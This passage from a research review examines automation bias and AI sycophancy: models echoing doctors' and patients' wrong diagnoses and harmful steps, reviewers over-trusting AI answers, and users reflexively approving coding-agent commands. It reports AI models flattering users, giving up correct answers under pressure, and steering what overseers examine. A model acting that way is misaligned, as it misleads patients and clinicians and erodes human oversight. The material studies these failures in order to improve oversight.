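The model again had instructions to do its own analysis and not to mimic the doctor. The table shows how the input changed the share of runs in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the model's list.

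| Input | Average change | Range across configurations | Configurations with a clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | +20.4 points | +9.2 to +44.2 | 21 of 21 |
| Misleading | −5.4 points | −29.8 to +0.2 | 14 of 21 |

The misleading input mainly left out the correct diagnosis, without any argument for a wrong one, and this was enough to make many models leave it out too. Similarly, readers in the mammography experiments became less likely to recall a woman with cancer when CAD had not marked the cancer.

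GPT-4o had the largest fall, 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time by itself and 65.1% of the time after misleading input. If a doctor missed the diagnosis and shared her list, GPT-5 would therefore be about one-seventh less likely to list the correct diagnosis and give her a chance to notice the mistake.

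Models also repeated the harmful steps. Clinicians rated the harm each step could cause the patient, from mild to fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at their highest reasoning settings. These percentages are consistent with only 27 potentially fatal steps, so small differences between models mean little.

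Some of these repetitions were coincidences. Gemini 3 Pro suggested 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once after seeing them, but its average overlap with the harmful steps rose by at most about half a percentage point, so it would probably have suggested most of them anyway. GPT-4o's average overlap rose by 34 points, which is much clearer evidence of copying.

### Useful updating and echoing

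A model should change its answer when a doctor supplies a good reason. The 20-point gain from expert input does not show that this happened, because the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis. A model that copied the whole list would have improved even if it had not recognised the right answer.

At least some of the gain came from copying. The share of runs in which the model and the expert shared three or more diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Each case had only one correct final diagnosis, so the models were also copying the expert's other suggestions. Lopez and colleagues could not determine how much of the gain came from copying.

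Either way, the gain helps a doctor little if she already has the correct diagnosis on her list. She needs the model most when her list lacks it, and in those cases sharing the list tended to make the model perform worse.

A further experiment is a better test of whether models respond to the merits of an argument. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose one diagnosis. If the model chose wrongly, they presented a doctor's argument for the correct diagnosis, and if it chose correctly, they presented an argument for a plausible but wrong one.

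| Model | Accepted the right correction | Gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, no extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B, with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost every argument, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to change its answer when the doctor was right as when the doctor was wrong, so its agreement was informative. However, it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments.

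The effect of giving reasons differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the doctor explained the alternative, and 16.5% of the time when the doctor merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way more often to bare assertions (73.9%) than to explained alternatives (42.9%). Claude may evaluate reasons critically but defer to an unexplained opinion as a professional judgment, although the experiment did not test this.

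*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026) also found that Gemini models resisted pressure best in longer medical conversations, followed by OpenAI's models and then Claude models. Models were easier to talk out of their answers on multiple-choice questions with a clear right answer than on ambiguous diagnostic cases.

### Ways to reduce echoing

More reasoning helped some models. Misleading input lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. The loss for Qwen3 fell from 11.7 points to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no consistent benefit, partly because misleading input did not affect them much to begin with.

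But the models that resisted wrong arguments after more reasoning also resisted correct ones. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models were more accurate overall but could use their reasoning to justify a user's wrong suggestion, especially when the user claimed authority.

Another remedy was to state the doctor's uncertainty. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's input, told the model that the doctor was inexperienced, or did both. They tested these changes on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three changes restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini had lost to misleading input, and none removed the benefit of expert input. With the statement of uncertainty, Claude was slightly more accurate than with no input from the doctor.

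These changes also reduced the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in more than half of a model's runs, from 24.2% to 1.2% on average. However, GPT-5 still repeated many of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and one of the changes raised the share it repeated from 40.7% to 51.9%, an increase of three steps if there were 27 in total.

The software could add the same statement to every case, so the benefit does not depend on doctors recognising when they are wrong. If doctors had to decide when to add it, they might leave it out when they were confident but mistaken.

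The researchers also tried running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps. The method works when a model repeats a bad suggestion only occasionally, but not when it does so in nearly every run. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering.

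Lopez and colleagues showed that a doctor's mistake can enter a model's answer. They did not measure how the models' answers affected doctors, so their experiments don't show how often a doctor then believes the repeated mistake.

### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Other trials studied how doctors respond to a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

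| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These scores appear to cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the errors did not affect the other three, the reasoning score would have fallen by about 28 points on the altered cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger still.

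Like the Cologne experiment with mammograms, the trial had no group without AI, so the difference includes the loss of the AI's help as well as the harm it caused. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the help and harm from AI advice separately. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw answers from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. CORA used the model Llama 4 Scout to search medical sources and cite them in its answers. It received only the question, so it could not copy the doctor's answer.

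The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. They adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, but they also gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong.

Their response depended heavily on whether they thought CORA's sources supported its answer.

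| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor was right and kept the answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers seemed well supported. Doctors rated the sources themselves, and those who already found a wrong answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible. The figures therefore do not prove that the citations caused doctors to give up right answers, and they come from only 48 decisions.

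In the experiment, CORA raised accuracy by 11.8 points because it often disagreed with doctors who were wrong. If it had instead repeated each doctor's answer on a random half of the questions, and the doctors had otherwise behaved the same way, the gain would have been only about six points.

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing in other settings too. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. It also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

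Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions, in which persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the AI more whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training, but did not disappear.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not clearly differ either. But the researchers did not insert errors to see whether doctors would catch them, and the notes may have been similar because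 the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions the doctors would have reached without it.

### Patients who bring their own diagnosis

A patient's opinion can sway a model as well. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) describes an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his doctor's treatment would make it worse. He refused treatment, even after two doctors contradicted the chatbot, which had cited their research. He changed his mind too late and died of the cancer.

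To study how models respond to such beliefs, the researchers had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases written in the patient's own words. Another model then played the patient and repeated a belief for three turns without adding any symptoms or other evidence. The patient claimed to have a condition close to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, or a condition the researchers had made up.

On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations. The rate rose to 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one. Gemma 3 27B accepted an invented disease half the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did. A version of Gemma with medical training accepted invented diseases about half as often as the original.

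The models' diagnoses also depended on how the patient argued. When patients said that they had a rare disease and that doctors had long dismissed them, the models adopted their belief 43.0% of the time. When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, the models changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, more often than they did for most patients who named one.

Counting only the cases where a model agrees with the patient understates the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a close but wrong diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations and changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. Some of these changes were probably unrelated to sycophancy, because the model also changed its answers fairly often after a neutral question.

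High confidence only partly kept the models from abandoning a diagnosis. The medically trained version of Gemma abandoned 1.9% of its most confident diagnoses after neutral questions, but 26.7% after the patient expressed doubt. The smaller of two Llama models abandoned 93.5% of its most confident diagnoses after the patient expressed doubt.

All nine models became less accurate. On questions based on US medical exams, accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points when the patient held a close but wrong belief. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which the researchers chose because they powered the free versions of popular chatbots, each lost about 12 points.

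The patients were simulated, and their descriptions contained more medical detail than most people would give. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results.

### Measuring whether doctors and models make the same mistakes

A second opinion is most useful when it is wrong on different cases from the first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, October 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often this happens before adopting a language model. Doctors would diagnose a set of past cases without help, and the model would diagnose the same cases without seeing the doctors' answers. The hospital would then count the cases both got right, only the doctor got wrong, only the model got wrong, and both got wrong.

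Their example uses invented figures for 1,000 cases. Only the doctor is wrong on 8.0%, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. The doctor's overall error rate is then 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on

9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%

of cases. The actual rate is about twice that, so the model would catch fewer of the doctor's mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

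Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the rate of shared errors exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, but they show that this would be hard to test. A doctor and a model with independent errors would make only about seven shared errors in 1,000 cases, too few for a precise estimate. Such a pair would pass the test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts check that many cases, especially if they had to repeat the test after every major software update.

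There is some evidence that doctors and models can complement each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which models' errors were more like one another than like doctors' errors. They know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own doctors and cases.

Amoei and colleagues also recommend repeating the test while doctors are using the model. The first test would overstate the model's value if doctors later shared their opinions with it, as doctors did in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

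### What no trial has yet combined

The effect of mutual deference depends on what information the model is given and when the doctor sees the model's answer. The trials described here cover three of the four combinations of these two factors.

| | Model sees only the case | Model also sees the doctor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor answers before seeing the model's answer | Chanda and colleagues | Everett and colleagues, doctor-first group |
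| Doctor can see the model's answer before deciding | Everett and colleagues, AI-first group; Qazi and colleagues | None of these trials |

The missing combination is a familiar way to use a chatbot. A doctor types in a case along with a hunch and reads the reply before settling on a diagnosis. The model can anchor on the hunch, and the doctor has no earlier, considered judgment to compare the reply with.

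The two groups in the trial by Everett and colleagues differed both in whether doctors could anchor on the language model and in whether the model could anchor on doctors. The trial therefore cannot show how much either kind of anchoring affected the results or whether the two make each other worse.

No published study appears to have varied the model's sycophancy and the reviewer's deference together. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest by comparing an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, but they did not vary how much people relied on the chatbot, and their participants were not doctors. Cheng and colleagues also varied how much the model agreed with people, but they measured people's trust as an outcome rather than varying it.

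A full test would need at least four groups, combining a more or less sycophantic model with conditions that made doctors more or less likely to defer to it. It would also need enough cases in which the doctor's first opinion was wrong, since a model that repeats the doctor's opinion does the most damage there. If sycophancy did more harm among the doctors who deferred more, this would be direct evidence that the two tendencies reinforce each other.

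Changing how much people defer may be the harder part. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a study in which warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw an AI system but not how much it influenced them. Instead of warning people, an experiment might have to change the order of work or the effort needed to check an answer.

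## People judging AI answers and approving the actions of AI agents

Companies pay people to judge AI answers, sometimes on subjects those people know little about. They also ask users to approve the actions of AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands. In both cases, the reviewer may have too little knowledge or time to check the model's work.

### Judges who know less than the model

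Scalable oversight means supervising AI models on tasks that people cannot easily check. In many scalable oversight methods, an AI model helps the human reviewer, for example by giving arguments for and against an answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple methods on people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and gave a final answer. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

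Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answers. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. But the published averages imply that they also gave a wrong answer to about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right, so overruling it lost more right answers than it gained. On these figures, the coherence index t was about 0.45.

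Participants deferred more to the model when it was right. On average, the odds they gave to its answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. In 40 of the 72 cases, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to chance and to how people worded their questions. The model may also have been sycophantic, echoing some participants' own correct guesses.

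Half of the participants had first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not clearly better, at 73% compared with 69% for the others. However, they moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

In the second experiment, people had more time, better pay and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested checking. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert, which may be why the list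 didn't improve scores.

Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. For example, a reader who confirms that an answer quotes the right statute may trust its conclusion without checking that the statute applies.

Another ten people researched the same questions without AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. The scores of people who saw the answers stayed close to the 75% they would have got by accepting every one. This suggests that seeing the answers made the scores of strong and weak researchers more alike, though ten people are too few to be sure.

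These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged several messages with the model did worse than those who asked once or not at all. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model does not.

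### The kind of help that causes over-reliance

Google DeepMind warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters might always defer to an AI assistant if it "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at the company by having people judge whether sentences written by its Gemini models were factually accurate.

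An AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several raters. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters and the AI worked separately, so neither could defer to the other.

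Jain and colleagues then showed different parts of the AI's work to separate groups of raters. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
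| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. The verdict alone did not clearly mislead them. Quoted evidence was the only form of help that clearly improved accuracy overall. Raters could check the quotes and draw their own conclusions, and the AI may have found useful sources even when it misjudged them.

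The coherence index t rose from 0.10 with no help to 0.15 with the evidence, because the evidence helped raters most when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, raters did no worse with the evidence than with no help, so a higher t does not always indicate harm.

When raters who saw the evidence judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. CAD may likewise have hurt the performance of the most discriminating mammogram readers in the UK trial more than that of the others.

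*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), covered a wider range of questions, including some about whether an AI system was deceiving someone. On questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about, raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

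Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. It doesn't meet the stricter test that Jain and colleagues used, because raters did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had without help. But the researchers also noticed that raters anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed the ones it was unsure about to human raters. This did not help the raters detect deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening, so the raters never had to consider whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A model can therefore weaken a review by choosing what the reviewer looks at, even if the reviewer answers every question independently.

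In the DeepMind tests and the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, raters saw output that the AI had already produced. Like CAD, the AI could not adapt to the rater's opinion, so these results also cover only people's deference to the AI.

### What an approval rate can show

Before a coding agent runs a command that could change or delete something, it often asks the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, but also says most of the commands are probably safe.

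A high approval rate shows deference only if some of the approved actions were wrong. Suppose that ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous. A user who rejects those ten and 290 harmless ones approves 97% of the commands, and so does a user who rejects 300 harmless ones and approves all ten dangerous ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out how many dangerous commands people miss. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

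Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them. Testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why the automated check would replace permission requests by default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also did not report how often the check would have blocked safe commands in the study. Still, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and most of them probably did not read it carefully.

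Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose which method to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they were doing.

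In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reports no measurements of its own, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this problem "approval fatigue". They point out that an agent's user has to both get work done and supervise the agent, and that frequent requests interrupt the work. The user may approve a command just to get back to work, without forming any opinion of it. This differs from a radiologist who considers a shadow and then defers to the software's assessment, but the dangerous command still runs. If developers treat such approvals as a sign of success, they may also train agents to produce plans that are easy to skim.

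### Defects that pass the tests

Permission requests show the user what the agent is about to do, but mistakes in finished work can be harder to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic test that also explained the problem. In the other two the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

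Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Passed tests seem to have reassured them much as unmarked mammograms reassured CAD users, leading to omission errors.

Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so the gap overstates how much longer successful participants spent checking. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements did not reliably show who would find a defect.

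Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the tasks' widely varying difficulty, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people.

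In the experiment, people approved defective work and felt sure of it. Programmers also miss defects in one another's code, and every reviewer knew that an agent had written this code, so the experiment does not show how much of this the agent caused.

### Reviewing the plan instead of each step

People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plan than to its individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a plan that contains no error because they want something different, but the 39% figure does show that they don't approve everything by reflex.

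*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised a risky moment as one that needed their judgment.

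Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. The danger is that developers may approve a plan instead of checking what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

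People may not judge an AI agent's work more accurately when its errors are easier to look for. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface reduced the time people spent finding an agent's errors and increased their confidence, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

All these studies examined whether people would catch an agent's mistakes. None measured whether the agent changed its plan or its account of its work to suit the person's opinion. If an agent does this, a user who suggests a poor approach and then reviews the resulting plan may be approving their own idea.

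### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Article 14 obliges providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. The design must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name.

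A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These exceptions matter because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology.

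The rule resembles double reading in breast screening and has a similar weakness. Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's conclusion, although Dutch and English screening data suggest that knowing it sways second readers. Even if the two people work separately, both start from the system's proposed match, so they may anchor on the same wrong answer. Their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than two independent identifications.

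Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as biometrics and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 applies only to some AI systems. It usually does not cover a programmer who approves the commands of an ordinary coding agent.

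### Whether naming the bias reduces it

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Several experiments support this objection. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, yet the raters still relied on it too heavily. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained in AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The warnings and training may have helped, but they did not remove the problem.

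Article 14 requires more than awareness, since providers must also design systems that people can oversee. The DeepMind tests suggest that design can succeed where warnings fail, since the help that remained once the AI's verdict and reasoning were removed did not mislead raters. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a provider could supply warnings, explanations and a stop button without knowing whether reviewers notice mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing this by planting known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

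Others expect people to adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives users a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to approve actions partway through a longer plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

The evidence on adaptation is mixed. DeepMind's raters became more accurate with practice, but seeing the AI's full output then hurt their accuracy more than it helped. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them which of their solutions had failed. Users of an agent that seldom makes mistakes rarely get such feedback, just as radiologists rarely learn which cancers their software has missed.

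## Review procedures tested for keeping a first judgment independent

In several of the experiments above, reviewers still relied too heavily on AI despite training and warnings. Researchers have also tried changing the review itself, for example by delaying the AI's answer, rewording it, or reminding reviewers who is responsible. Most of the participants were students or online workers. A few experiments recruited doctors or radiologists, but none of these measured decisions about real patients.

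### Showing CAD prompts late

Kunar tested whether people do better if they search a mammogram before seeing CAD's marks, as US rules require. University students with no medical training learned to recognise cancers that Kunar had pasted onto healthy mammograms, then searched 1,000 images under each procedure. One image in ten contained a cancer. CAD marked 60 of the 100 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 images and left 20 unmarked. It also put false marks on a quarter of the healthy images.

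Each of the two experiments had 20 students and compared prompts that appeared at once with another procedure.

| Experiment | When the prompts appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | Only if the student asked | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | At once | 29% | No clear difference |
| 2 | After the student's first answer | 21% | No clear difference |

The miss rate was high with prompts on request because the students asked for them on only 34% of images. When they asked, they missed about as many cancers as with prompts shown immediately. Kunar cites an earlier experiment in which prompts on request helped readers more than automatic ones, but cancers were much more common in its images. Letting readers choose keeps most judgments independent but leaves most images without a second opinion.

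Showing CAD prompts after students gave their first answer reduced missed cancers without clearly adding false alarms, and Kunar recommends this order for all clinics. But the students may not have judged the images any better. They improved most clearly on cancers where CAD had marked the wrong place. They spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first, so they probably weren't searching again. Kunar suggests that they trusted the mark and changed their answer. They only had to say whether there was a cancer, so a student who mistook a harmless marked area for cancer was scored as correct even though the real cancer was elsewhere.

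Late prompts made no clear difference to how often students missed unmarked cancers, the kind on which CAD seemed to do most harm in London. But students missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers when the prompts came late and 6% when they came at once, perhaps because people who have given an answer tend to dismiss evidence against it.

Whether late prompts help therefore depends on how often CAD is right. The published averages imply that late prompts cut misses by at most about 28 percentage points on the cancers that CAD had not marked correctly, and raised them by five points on the rest. If CAD marked 90% of cancers correctly and these effects stayed the same, the overall change in misses would be

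(90% × 5) − (10% × 28) = +1.7 points

Late prompts would then cause slightly more misses than early ones. The estimate is rough because it is based on 20 students, but it shows how a test with many wrong prompts can overstate the benefit of a procedure that makes people resist prompts.

Readers' first judgments may not be fully independent, because readers know that prompts are coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the prompts appeared than they did without CAD.

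### Radiologists who answered first

In an experiment by Fogliato and Chappidi, 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment from the start, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

The AI flagged any finding that it rated at least 60% likely. Findings just above and just below that cutoff have nearly the same rating, so a sudden jump in the radiologists' answers at the cutoff shows how much the flag itself influenced them. Having radiologists answer before they saw the AI's output, instead of showing it to them at once, roughly halved the estimated jump, from 24 percentage points to 11.

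The difference was mostly in findings that did not need urgent care. Radiologists reported 76% of those the AI flagged if they saw its result immediately, and 65% if they gave their own answer first. For urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may judge urgent findings more carefully whatever the AI shows them.

Greater independence did not make the radiologists clearly more accurate. Those who answered first were 90% accurate overall, compared with 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings that experts are least likely to dispute, radiologists who answered first did better when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and worse when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

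The radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 initial answers, and kept their original answer in about 95% of disagreements with the AI. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted a second opinion from a colleague 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. These rates varied widely between individuals. But if committing first does make people settle disagreements alone, it removes some of the benefit of having two independent opinions.

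Answering first took no measurable extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. However, those who answered first called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others, and rated it lower for speeding up their work.

Studies of doctors offer less support for commit-first review. The six radiologists in Milan followed altered AI categories almost as often when they made their own decision first as when they saw the AI's category first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who could see the AI's analysis before answering made better final decisions than those who answered first. Committing first reliably records what the reviewer thought alone, but the final decision can still suffer if the reviewer then accepts wrong advice or ignores good advice.

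### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that a person has to think about it. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 online workers:

- Participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.
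- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

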